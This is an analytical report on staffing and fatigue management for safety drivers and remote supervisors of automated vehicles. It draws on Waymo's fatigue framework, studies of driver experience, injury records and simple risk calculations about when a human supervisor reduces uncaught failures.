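Some automated cars now drive with nobody supervising from inside, and Waymo's had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Developers still use safety drivers when they test new software or hardware or start driving in a new city. They publish little about crew sizes, shift lengths or breaks, and the most detailed accounts are several years old.

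### One person or two?

*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) recommends that new safety drivers, whom Waymo calls autonomous specialists, start out in pairs. Those who pass an assessment can work alone, but only with certain versions of the software. Drivers who are often or severely tired should get extra support from their employer before they work alone.

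Testers usually work for a company other than the one developing the cars. Transdev employs testers for Waymo, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Favaro and colleagues leave shift schedules and many decisions about tired drivers to the employer, and do not give a maximum shift length or say how many test cars carry two people.

Waymo put two people in its cars on night shifts after one of its drivers fell asleep in 2018, but it may have relaxed that rule since. Just before 1am on a Monday in May 2024, a speeding car hit a Waymo test vehicle from behind on a Los Angeles freeway. The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind* mentions a test driver in the driver's seat but no second person. This is weak evidence that the rule changed, because a crash report might leave out a passenger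 who was not hurt.

Favaro and colleagues explain why Waymo does not count on a second specialist to notice that the first is tired. The second specialist sits to one side, facing forward, and cannot see the driver's face clearly. The second specialist may also be busy with other tasks, or may have trouble staying alert if watching the driver is their only task. In listening sessions, specialists took some pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague, and were reluctant to report one they felt close to. They also tended to time their breaks to suit the other person. Some took less responsibility for noticing their own tiredness, assuming they were fine until their colleague spoke up. This resembles the social loafing that experimenters found in pairs.

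These observations are useful because they come from real crews, but Waymo published no figures with them, and the company saves money when one person can do the job. They are also more about tiredness than about spotting hazards. A second specialist who fails to notice that the driver is sleepy may still see a cyclist the car has missed. Favaro and colleagues do not report whether pairs catch more of the software's failures than specialists working alone.

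Less is known about the other fleets. Richman reports that Zoox was still testing modified Toyota Highlanders with drivers on board in July 2026. Avride had an operator in the driver's seat in all the incidents it reported to US regulators. Tesla has at least sometimes split the job between a monitor behind the wheel and a remote operator, as in the two Austin crashes. The eight Chinese companies whose drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed in 2022 used one safety driver per car, sometimes accompanied by engineers. Most of these companies have not disclosed their drivers' shift lengths and breaks, or how closely they watch the drivers on camera. The same is largely true of companies that test automated trucks.

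### Waymo's fatigue programme

Waymo's concern with tired supervisors goes back to Google's trial with its own employees in 2012 and 2013. Favaro and colleagues report results that Google's earlier account left out. By the end, every participant had clearly been inattentive at some point, and some had slept at the wheel for long periods. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66 percent of drives longer than 30 minutes, but in only 11 percent of drives shorter than 15 minutes.

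A longer drive allows more time for a lapse, so some of this difference would appear even if the chance of a lapse were the same in every minute. If the short drives averaged ten minutes, an 11 percent chance of a lapse would grow to 66 percent at a constant rate only after about 93 minutes. Unless the longer drives were typically that long, people probably became more likely to lapse as a drive went on.

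The programme mainly targets unintended lapses, whether from too little sleep or a dull task. It was not designed to stop drivers from choosing to watch a television show, although its cameras might catch them. Favaro and colleagues present it as 20 recommended measures, so it is not proof of what every Waymo crew does in 2026.

Specialists learn the causes and signs of fatigue in training. When they begin or resume supervising, they fill in a short online survey, rating how sleepy they have felt in the past five minutes on a nine-point scale. Anyone who scores 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or more should consider taking a break and then repeat the survey. Employers are not supposed to use the answers to judge performance, because that would give specialists a reason to claim they were alert.

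During the drive, a camera tracks the specialist's eyes and head. If it detects tiredness or distraction, the system can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It also sends live video to several people elsewhere, who independently rate the specialist on a five-level scale from "not drowsy" to "extremely drowsy". These raters also check other specialists from time to time, and they do not know which videos the system has flagged, so the flags cannot influence their ratings. If one rater sees severe tiredness on a routine check, a supervisor should act at once without waiting for the others to agree.

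Waymo also comes closer than any other documented fleet to giving specialists work to fill uneventful driving. Specialists can comment on the car's driving or label what they see whenever they like. If they have done neither for a certain time or distance, the car plays a spoken prompt. The prompt might be a question about current driving conditions, which the specialist would answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Waymo may vary the timing so that experienced specialists cannot predict the next prompt.

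A specialist who misses a prompt may get another one. After a second miss, support staff may call, start watching the video or trigger an alarm. If the answers suggest serious tiredness, the vehicle may have to pull over. Specialists who have recently made mistakes or answered slowly may get prompts more often. Any specialist can ignore a prompt when they need to focus on the road.

Favaro and colleagues justify these tasks with the theory that people perform best when moderately stimulated. They acknowledge that each task helps only briefly, so the prompts have to continue. Their example question, about the road, may be the wrong kind, since such questions did not help in Mishler and Chen's experiment. The system looks for gaps in what the specialist does, so someone silently watching a crowded junction could seem as idle as someone dozing. Pressing the right button shows that a specialist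 is awake, but not that they are ready to intervene if the car drives at a pedestrian.

The car also gives an alert whenever control passes to the human. If the specialist does nothing before or after the change, the car can give a second alert and, if there is still no response, notify support staff. This would have been useful in Waymo's 2018 crash, when a sleeping driver accidentally switched off the software. A call from support might not have woken the driver in time, but support staff would have known that nobody was driving.

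The remaining measures concern rest. Favaro told Axios in *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) that more coffee is not the solution. Specialists can take extra breaks when they choose, and staff can offer one after a poor rating or a series of missed prompts. An employer can move a tired specialist to work off the road, so that admitting tiredness does not feel like a punishment. When shifts have to change, they should start later each day, because people sleep better that way.

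Waymo combines 20 measures because it has not found a single one that works well enough, and because its cameras, surveys and raters can each be wrong. This is sensible when the evidence is uncertain. But Favaro and colleagues do not report how many failures specialists missed before and after the programme began, and they say most research on such measures concerns other kinds of work. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the measures matter.

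### What the work is like

Most of the safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed had previously been taxi, truck or ride-hailing drivers. Their training lasted from a few weeks to a few months, and one driver said about half of his group failed the exams. After the first months, their employers paid less attention to whether they understood the car correctly.

That understanding does not last, because each new version of the software can behave differently. One driver said it took about a year to get to know the car. Others said engineers gave them only a rough idea of what an update had changed and did not know when the car might fail. A driver may therefore have thousands of miles of good experience with a car but very little with its current software. Treating an update as a new machine might make drivers watch more closely for a while, but an update is especially dangerous if they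 carry over their old trust.

Many drivers learned how the car worked by talking to the engineers who rode with them. One tried to stay on good terms with a particular engineer so they would work together more often. A companion can therefore improve a driver's supervision by explaining what the car is likely to get wrong, even if the companion never spots a hazard. The experiments with pairs did not test this benefit.

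Of the 26 Chinese drivers, 21 said they would rather take control in a risky situation even if the car might be making the right decision. Many drivers on Volvo's test track did the opposite and waited for the car to act, but they were facing a real obstacle, while the Chinese drivers were describing what they would do. One of the Chinese drivers admitted that on an empty road he occasionally let the car keep behaving strangely because he was curious what it would do.

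Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, followed six experienced bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire in 2023. For five weeks it ran on a 12-minute circuit of a business park at up to 20 miles an hour. It then spent seven weeks on a longer route to a railway station, where it reached 40 miles an hour. The working day ran from 7am to 6.30pm with two half-hour breaks, but two operators were usually on board and took turns at the wheel. They began with two-hour turns, found these intense and switched to one hour, then went back to two hours within four days.

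None of the six said they were bored or had trouble concentrating, and most thought they could supervise for longer at a time. They felt less tired than after an ordinary bus shift. The bus had no incidents or near misses. Most came to feel they did not need a colleague on board, and the bus company agreed to let them choose whether to work alone.

The bus kept the operators busy, however. On the first route, three of them said they took over two to four times per circuit, or once every three to six minutes, not counting roadworks and the places where they always had to drive. They also had passengers to talk to and a pause after each circuit. Flower and colleagues suggest that the automation's limitations may have helped the operators perform better than they would have with a perfect bus. This fits the view that a supervisor needs events to stay alert, but the study cannot confirm it, because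 nobody measured the operators' attention or response times. The company had also picked the operators for their good records, and they were keen for the trials to continue.

The operators' trust in the bus grew within weeks. At first, one said, they took control "for every small reason", but later they gave it more time to correct itself. On the second route, one operator saw the bus mount the kerb at a roundabout and did not take over immediately, because it often went close to the kerb and usually corrected itself. He hesitated even though he was awake, interested in his work and looking at the mistake. This is a small example of the problem on Volvo's test track, and it shows that professional drivers can have it too.

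Flower and colleagues conclude that longer turns may be possible on similarly stimulating routes. That is risky to conclude from the self-reports of six enthusiastic people, since tired people often do not notice their attention slipping, and riskier still to apply to a bus that seldom needs help. In an earlier review, *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses*, Calvert, Parkin and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a commercial service would need longer shifts than a trial and would ideally use a vehicle that works better. They also describe an experiment by Saxby and colleagues that compared two kinds of tiredness. Constant steering and adjusting left people distressed and overloaded, while monitoring with almost nothing to do left them disengaged, and only the disengaged group got worse at braking or steering in an emergency. A bus driver's stamina in city traffic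 may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same person will supervise.

### Injuries from hard braking

Some test drivers still have plenty to react to. In August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch published an analysis of workplace injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. It found 16 injuries among Waymo's contracted test drivers in 2024 and 2025 and up to eight at Zoox, mostly from hard braking. BGR reports that Transdev recorded 11 of the injuries in 2025, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after a car braked for no known reason.

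Zoox's test drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. According to Richman, this happens when the system wrongly detects something on the road. One employee said the whole system sometimes shuts down and stops the car abruptly, even at high speed. In a Waymo vehicle, the steering wheel turned suddenly and caught a driver's hand. Drivers can therefore be hurt by keeping their hands near the wheel, ready to take over.

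The records show that test cars were still braking or swerving violently enough to injure people, but not how often. They leave out jolts that hurt nobody, and calculating an injury rate would require the number of hours test drivers spent in the cars. Without those hours, two dozen injuries could mean that the cars drove roughly or that the fleet was very large.

Injuries from sudden braking show little about whether drivers were paying attention. A driver who is watching the road carefully has no warning when the car brakes for something that is not there, so an injured driver was not necessarily inattentive. The jolts also don't prove that drivers stay alert between them, because a sudden stop attracts attention only for a moment, after the car has made its mistake.

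The kind of mistake also matters. Braking for nothing is the opposite error to failing to brake for a cyclist. Drivers who have felt many unnecessary stops might conclude that the software is unreliable and watch it closely, or that it is overcautious and can be relied on to stop. To find out which, a company would have to test its drivers with failures to brake. It should not leave unnecessary braking in to keep drivers awake. One driver told Chu and colleagues that frequent abrupt braking at her previous company often left her in a bad mood by the end of the day, and that she felt much better in a smoother car.

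### What the rules ask

California requires the test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and be able to take control immediately, unless the developer has a permit to test without a driver. One person can meet this requirement. In 2022, when Chu and colleagues did their interviews, China required human supervision of every car tested on public roads, whatever its level of automation.

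Chinese law also made safety drivers responsible for what the car did, so if the software broke a traffic law, the driver got the penalty points. An employer might pay some compensation but could not remove the points. Eight of the drivers said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident. Harsher consequences for missing a failure should give drivers a stronger reason to watch. But some felt they would be blamed for a crash whatever they did, either for being involved if they had taken over before it or for failing at their job if they had not. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their employer assigned responsibility unfairly.

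The UK's code of practice for trials similarly makes the safety driver responsible for safe operation at all times. According to Calvert and colleagues' summary of the 2019 version, safety drivers on public roads should have several years' experience with the class of vehicle, know what the system can and cannot do, and be able to anticipate when they will need to step in. The organisation running the trial must train them properly and set rules of conduct, for instance on alcohol and drugs. Safety drivers should also look like ordinary drivers to avoid alarming or distracting other road users.

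In 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of large manufacturers, published more detailed guidance on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. The guidance may include checklists and briefings before a drive, so that drivers know about changes to the software or hardware, and reports afterwards on how the drive went. The Chinese drivers' complaints about unexplained updates show why such briefings would be useful.

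J3018, a set of guidelines for road tests from the engineering body SAE, suggests that drivers of late prototypes may not need as much specialised training as drivers of early ones. Favaro and colleagues warn against applying this idea to fatigue and complacency, because a car that drives better leaves its driver with less to do. They thought J3018 and the British guide for safety operators offered little on fatigue beyond short mentions of driver monitoring. Their criticism carries some weight because their company has to find drivers for late prototypes and would save money by training them less.

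Test drivers' hours are generally not limited, but US federal rules restrict how long commercial truck drivers can be at the wheel, including those who test Waymo's automated trucks. These limits address tiredness from long days, but they allow far longer stretches than the half hour after which people began to miss signals on Mackworth's clock.

In its 2019 report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and recommended that the state require developers to apply for permission to test and submit a plan for managing the risk of inattentive operators. It also asked federal regulators to require safety assessments from every company that tests automated vehicles on public roads, and to check whether the companies' plans included ways of keeping operators engaged. The request for compulsory assessments was still open in July 2026.

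## How should staffing change as the vehicles improve?

A regulator reviewing a developer's safety assessment would have to decide whether one driver is enough for a particular car. That depends on how often the car fails and how many of its failures the driver catches. Multiplying the failure rate by the miss rate gives the rate at which failures get past both of them:

uncaught failures per mile = failures per mile × miss rate.

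Better software lowers the failure rate, but it can also raise the miss rate by giving the supervisor less reason to watch. The table uses invented figures to illustrate how the two rates might combine. The last column assumes a speed of 25 miles an hour, or 40 hours per 1,000 miles.

| Car | Failures per 1,000 miles | Miss rate | Uncaught failures per 1,000 miles | Hours of supervision per failure caught |
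|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 4 |
| Middle | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 57 |
| Late | 0.1 | 60% | 0.06 | 1,000 |

The middle car fails a tenth as often as the early one, but its supervisor misses 15 times as large a share of the failures, so the risk rises by half. The car is reliable enough to bore its supervisor but still fails too often to drive unsupervised. The risk falls again later because the miss rate cannot exceed 100 percent. If a supervisor already misses 30 percent of failures, that share can grow at most 3.3 times, so a further tenfold improvement in the car must reduce the overall risk.

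Uncaught failures peak in the middle only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. If the early car's supervisor missed 20 percent of failures instead of 2 percent, that car would have 2 uncaught failures per 1,000 miles. The middle car could not have more than 1, even if its supervisor missed every failure. In the gauge experiments, the people who did best still missed up to a fifth of the failures, so the peak requires early supervisors to do much better than that.

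Supervisors may stay alert if the car's mistakes are frequent, visible and familiar, like those of the early cruise control that Gerdes described. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* makes a similar argument about ordinary cruise control, but bases it on common experience rather than measurements.

The total number of uncaught failures can also rise while the rate per mile falls. If a developer drives the late car ten times as far as the middle one, the number of uncaught failures doubles. The calculation also treats every failure as equally serious, although a late car's few remaining failures could be more dangerous than an early car's many small ones.

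### A safety case that includes the driver

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Koopman and Osyk (2019) outline one for test fleets in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The developer has to show that the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, that the supervisor handles the failure adequately, and that the car fails in a way that people can supervise effectively.

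The least familiar of these requirements concerns how the car fails. Under it, a car that seldom fails can still be unfit for testing with a human supervisor. A sudden swerve may not give any driver enough time to react, and the driver of a car that fails once a month may be unprepared when it does.

Koopman and Osyk use the same multiplication as the table, but warn that human performance does not change in proportion to the failure rate. A developer therefore cannot assume that a trained driver will catch the car's mistakes. It needs evidence about its own drivers and current software, and must update that evidence when the software improves. Uber did roughly the opposite when it planned for lone operators to supervise its more mature software. BTW Media similarly argues that a developer should prove that its whole chain of fallbacks works before exposing the public to the car.

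The miss rate also differs by kind of failure. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagines a car that stops at only half of stop signs. Its driver would be ready to brake at every one. If the car had stopped 999 times in a row, hardly anybody would be ready when it drove through the thousandth. Drivers learn which of a car's abilities they can rely on, so the same person might watch closely at stop signs and pay no attention at traffic lights.

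A developer should calculate uncaught failures separately for each kind of situation and then add them up, because the overall takeover rate can mislead. If a car still needs frequent help at junctions, its overall rate may look like that of an early car, even though its drivers have already stopped checking whether it detects red lights.

### What a developer would need to measure

Breaking down miss rates in three ways would help a developer choose a remedy. If drivers miss more as their shift goes on, they probably need shorter turns. If they miss more the longer it has been since their last takeover, complacency is more likely the problem, and planted failures or periods of manual driving should help more than rest. Miss rates by crew size would show whether a second observer is worth the wages.

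Takeover records list only the failures that somebody caught, so the developer also has to find the failures that caused no harm and that nobody reacted to. Reviewers could look for them in samples of video, or engineers could run newer software on old recordings to see where its output differs from what the car did.

Real failures soon become too rare for the purpose. The number of failures needed to estimate a miss rate *m* to within a margin *d*, with 95 percent confidence, is about

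1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*)/*d*².

Estimating a miss rate of 30 percent to within 5 percentage points takes 323 failures. A developer that wanted a separate estimate for each combination of four parts of the shift, three lengths of time since the last takeover and two crew sizes would need 24 estimates, and so about 7,750 failures. The middle car would have to drive 7.75 million miles to produce them. With two planted failures per shift, 100 crews could produce as many in about 39 working days. Analysing all the combinations together in one statistical model would take fewer failures.

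However, planting failures changes what the developer is trying to measure. A driver who catches two planted failures a shift never experiences the weeks without a failure that make drivers complacent, so the results would probably overestimate how well drivers catch failures in a fleet without planted ones. The developer could leave some drivers untested for weeks and then plant one failure, but each wait would produce only one result.

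The developer would also need to assign crews at random. Under Waymo's guidance, for example, new specialists start in pairs, so simply comparing pairs with lone drivers would partly compare beginners with experienced people.

### What each option changes, and what it costs

| Option | Effect on the calculation | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second observer | Lowers the miss rate if both people watch independently and either can stop the car | Another wage for every hour | Each may rely on the other |
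| Shorter turns | Lower the miss rate late in a turn | More drivers, or idle cars | Do little about complacency |
| Varied routes | May lower the miss rate, but unfamiliar roads may raise the failure rate | Less repetition for engineers who want to compare results | A busier route gives the driver more to check |
| Planted failures | Lower the miss rate and help to measure it | Engineering work and spoiled test time | Cannot safely imitate the worst failures |
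| Gaze monitoring | Reduces misses caused by looking away | Cameras, and staff to respond to alerts | Does not show whether the driver expects to act |
| Automatic braking | Prevents some of the crashes that the driver would not | A separate system, and some false stops | Covers only the hazards it can detect |
| Closed tracks | Keep failures away from the public | Track hire and staging | Offer few surprises |
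| No supervisor | Raises the miss rate to 100 percent | No driver's wage, but some remote staff | The public is exposed to every failure the car cannot handle itself |

Extra protection helps most midway through the vehicles' development. With the invented figures, perfect supervision would prevent another 0.2 failures per 1,000 miles in the early car, 0.3 in the middle car and 0.06 in the late one.

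In the middle car, adding a second observer whose misses are correlated with the driver's might cut the miss rate from 30 percent to 19.5 percent, as in the earlier example of two people watching together. The pair would catch about one more failure every 9,500 miles than the driver alone, and wages would double.

Breaks cost much less than a second observer. Aurora (2026) and six other companies answered questions from US senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. One of them, May Mobility, said it requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The same rule in a test car would add about 13 percent to the paid time. Per extra hour of pay, breaks would prevent as many failures as a second observer if they lowered the driver's miss rate from 30 percent to 28.6 percent. Nobody has shown that they would, but the improvement needed is small.

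Automatic braking adds another factor to the multiplication: the share of missed failures that the brakes also fail to handle. If the brakes prevented half of the crashes, the middle car's figure would fall from 0.3 to 0.15. Unlike a driver, the braking system does not become complacent as the car improves. But a person in dark clothing on an unlit road may be hard for both the driver and the sensors to see, so the real benefit could be smaller. Drivers who know about the brakes may also rely on them more.

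Cameras that track the driver's eyes would not have helped the Volvo employees who hit an obstacle while looking at it. Koopman argues that a system that tracks eyes should not only sound a warning but also make the car drive more cautiously until the driver is attentive again, and stop the car safely if the driver does not respond. Some drivers of ordinary cars wear sunglasses to hide their eyes from the camera, or hold a phone above the steering wheel so they seem to be watching the road. An employer that reviews videos of its drivers can catch this more easily than a carmaker can.

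Varied routes have the least supporting evidence. The mindlessness theory predicts that they would help, but the experiments with busier scenes are a reason to vary the surroundings without making them more crowded.

### Can a developer skip the middle?

Some companies have tried to skip the stage at which the automation is good but still needs a person ready to take over. In 2018, Truckinginfo reported that Daimler Trucks would aim directly for Level 4, in which a truck needs no help from a driver on suitable roads. It would skip Level 3, in which the driver can do something else but must take over within seconds when asked. Peter Vaughan Schmidt, the company's head of strategy, said a driver using a tablet would have to put it down and make a fast mental switch. Google had drawn a similar conclusion from its employees' behaviour in 2012.

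This is a good argument against selling such a vehicle, but testing still includes this stage, because software that will eventually fail once in 10,000 miles usually has to go through a period when it fails once in 1,000. Simulation and closed tracks can cover part of that period, but Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* argues that even tens of millions of miles on a private track would reveal little, because public roads are much less predictable. It adds that a car's record with safety drivers may not predict its record without them.

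The objection to skipping supervised road tests is that it moves the risk to the public. Even a bored supervisor catches most failures, so taking the driver out of the middle car would raise uncaught failures from 0.3 to 1 per 1,000 miles. The developer would save the wages, while pedestrians who never agreed to the test would face more than three times the risk. Those savings are a strong incentive, since the driver can account for more than half of the cost of a conventional taxi, according to *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). However, *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) warns that a company that cuts human involvement too far may go out of business after one high-profile crash.

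At some point the supervisor should leave. In the late car, the supervisor prevents 0.04 failures per 1,000 miles, or one in 25,000 miles. If supervisors cause crashes more often than that, for instance by falling asleep and switching off the software, the car is safer without them. Even if they don't, a company might prevent more harm by spending 1,000 hours of wages on something else.

Even if a car is safer alone than with a supervisor, its failure rate may still be too high, and showing that the rate is acceptable takes many miles. To be 95 percent confident that a car fails less than once in 10,000 miles, a developer needs about 30,000 miles without a failure. Showing that serious crashes are rare enough takes far more, since human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between them.

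A developer can also remove supervisors from one area at a time. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reports that Motional, which had offered supervised rides in Las Vegas since March 2026, began driverless ones in December. Motional limited these to downtown, selected pick-up points on the Strip and some shopping and entertainment areas. If a company starts with the places its cars handle best, the remaining safety drivers will work where failures are more common. They would have more to catch on each shift, which might keep them more alert.

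### One person and several cars

A remote supervisor can watch more than one car, which seems to solve the problem of having too little to do. If one car needs help once an hour, ten cars need it every six minutes on average. But two cars may need help at once. Suppose each request takes two minutes, so that each car needs help for a thirtieth of the time, and requests from different cars are unrelated. While the supervisor of *N* cars is helping one, the chance that at least one other also needs help is

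1 − (29/30)^(*N* − 1).

| Cars per supervisor | Average time between requests | Chance that another car also needs help | Time available to watch each car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 13% | 20% |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 26% | 10% |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 47% | 5% |

These figures are optimistic because they exclude the time needed to switch between cars and rest on the assumption that a busy supervisor works as fast as an idle one. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) tested the assumption about speed by giving participants an extra mental task while they answered requests from simulated vehicles. Participants reacted to new requests just as quickly but took longer to resolve them. A busy supervisor would therefore keep other cars waiting longer, which makes further conflicts more likely. *Introducing ROADS*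 (2025) cites earlier research that raises the related question of how many extra operators the other vehicles need when one of *N* vehicles needs a takeover. The number could be as high as *N* − 1.

As cars improve, an employer can keep remote supervisors as busy as before by giving them more cars. If each car needs help a tenth as often, a supervisor with 50 cars gets as many requests as one with five did before, and the chance of a conflict rises only from 13 to 15 percent. A safety driver's employer has no equivalent way to replace the missing events.

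This works only for failures that the car signals. A supervisor with 50 cars can watch each one 2 percent of the time, so a silent failure that leaves two seconds to react will almost always go unnoticed. Koopman points out that a company could still call this person the supervisor. In the United States, it might then claim that its cars are Level 2 and avoid state rules for automated vehicles, even if one person was watching ten of them.

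Remote supervision can be more realistic if people watch only the dangerous moments. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, considered automated cars joining a motorway. A computer calculates whether the joining car and another vehicle could both reach the merging point within the five to eight seconds that they say a person needs to take control. If so, a remote supervisor drives the car until it has merged. They measure success by the number of cars per supervisor.

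*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) applied the idea to a simulation of one day's traffic in three Californian counties. With a quarter of the vehicles automated, Los Angeles County needed at most 32 supervisors at once, compared with 5,067 if every automated car had its own. Most of this reduction comes from assuming that the cars need no supervision between merges, which a test fleet exists to check.

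They also calculated how often a car would find no supervisor free. If *a* is the average number of merges that need supervision at any moment and *k* is the number of supervisors, the share of merges that go unsupervised is

(*a*^*k*/*k*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^*k*/*k*!).

Large teams are more efficient. By the formula, two separate teams of four, each with an average of two merges to supervise, would leave 9.5 percent of merges unsupervised, while a single team of eight doing the same work would leave 3 percent.

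Demand also varies during the day. In the Los Angeles simulation, an average of only eight supervisors were busy, so the members of a team large enough for the peak would be idle three-quarters of the time on average. Hickert and colleagues suggest that this idle time could make the job easier, but they leave breaks and other human needs to later research. Waiting for a call is less demanding than watching for a silent failure, but an idle supervisor would still have to be ready to control a car at motorway speed within five seconds.

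Companies that already run driverless cars give their remote staff a more limited job. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for its 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. They respond to requests for information from the cars but do not watch them, and the car can reject their advice. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* contrasts this with China, where regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because a safety operator who must supervise the driving has much more to do than an assistant who answers questions.

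Remote assistants can also cause failures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. A remote assistant had given the car wrong information, which it did not reject. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot tell whether having one assistant for 43 cars leaves the assistants idle or overstretched.
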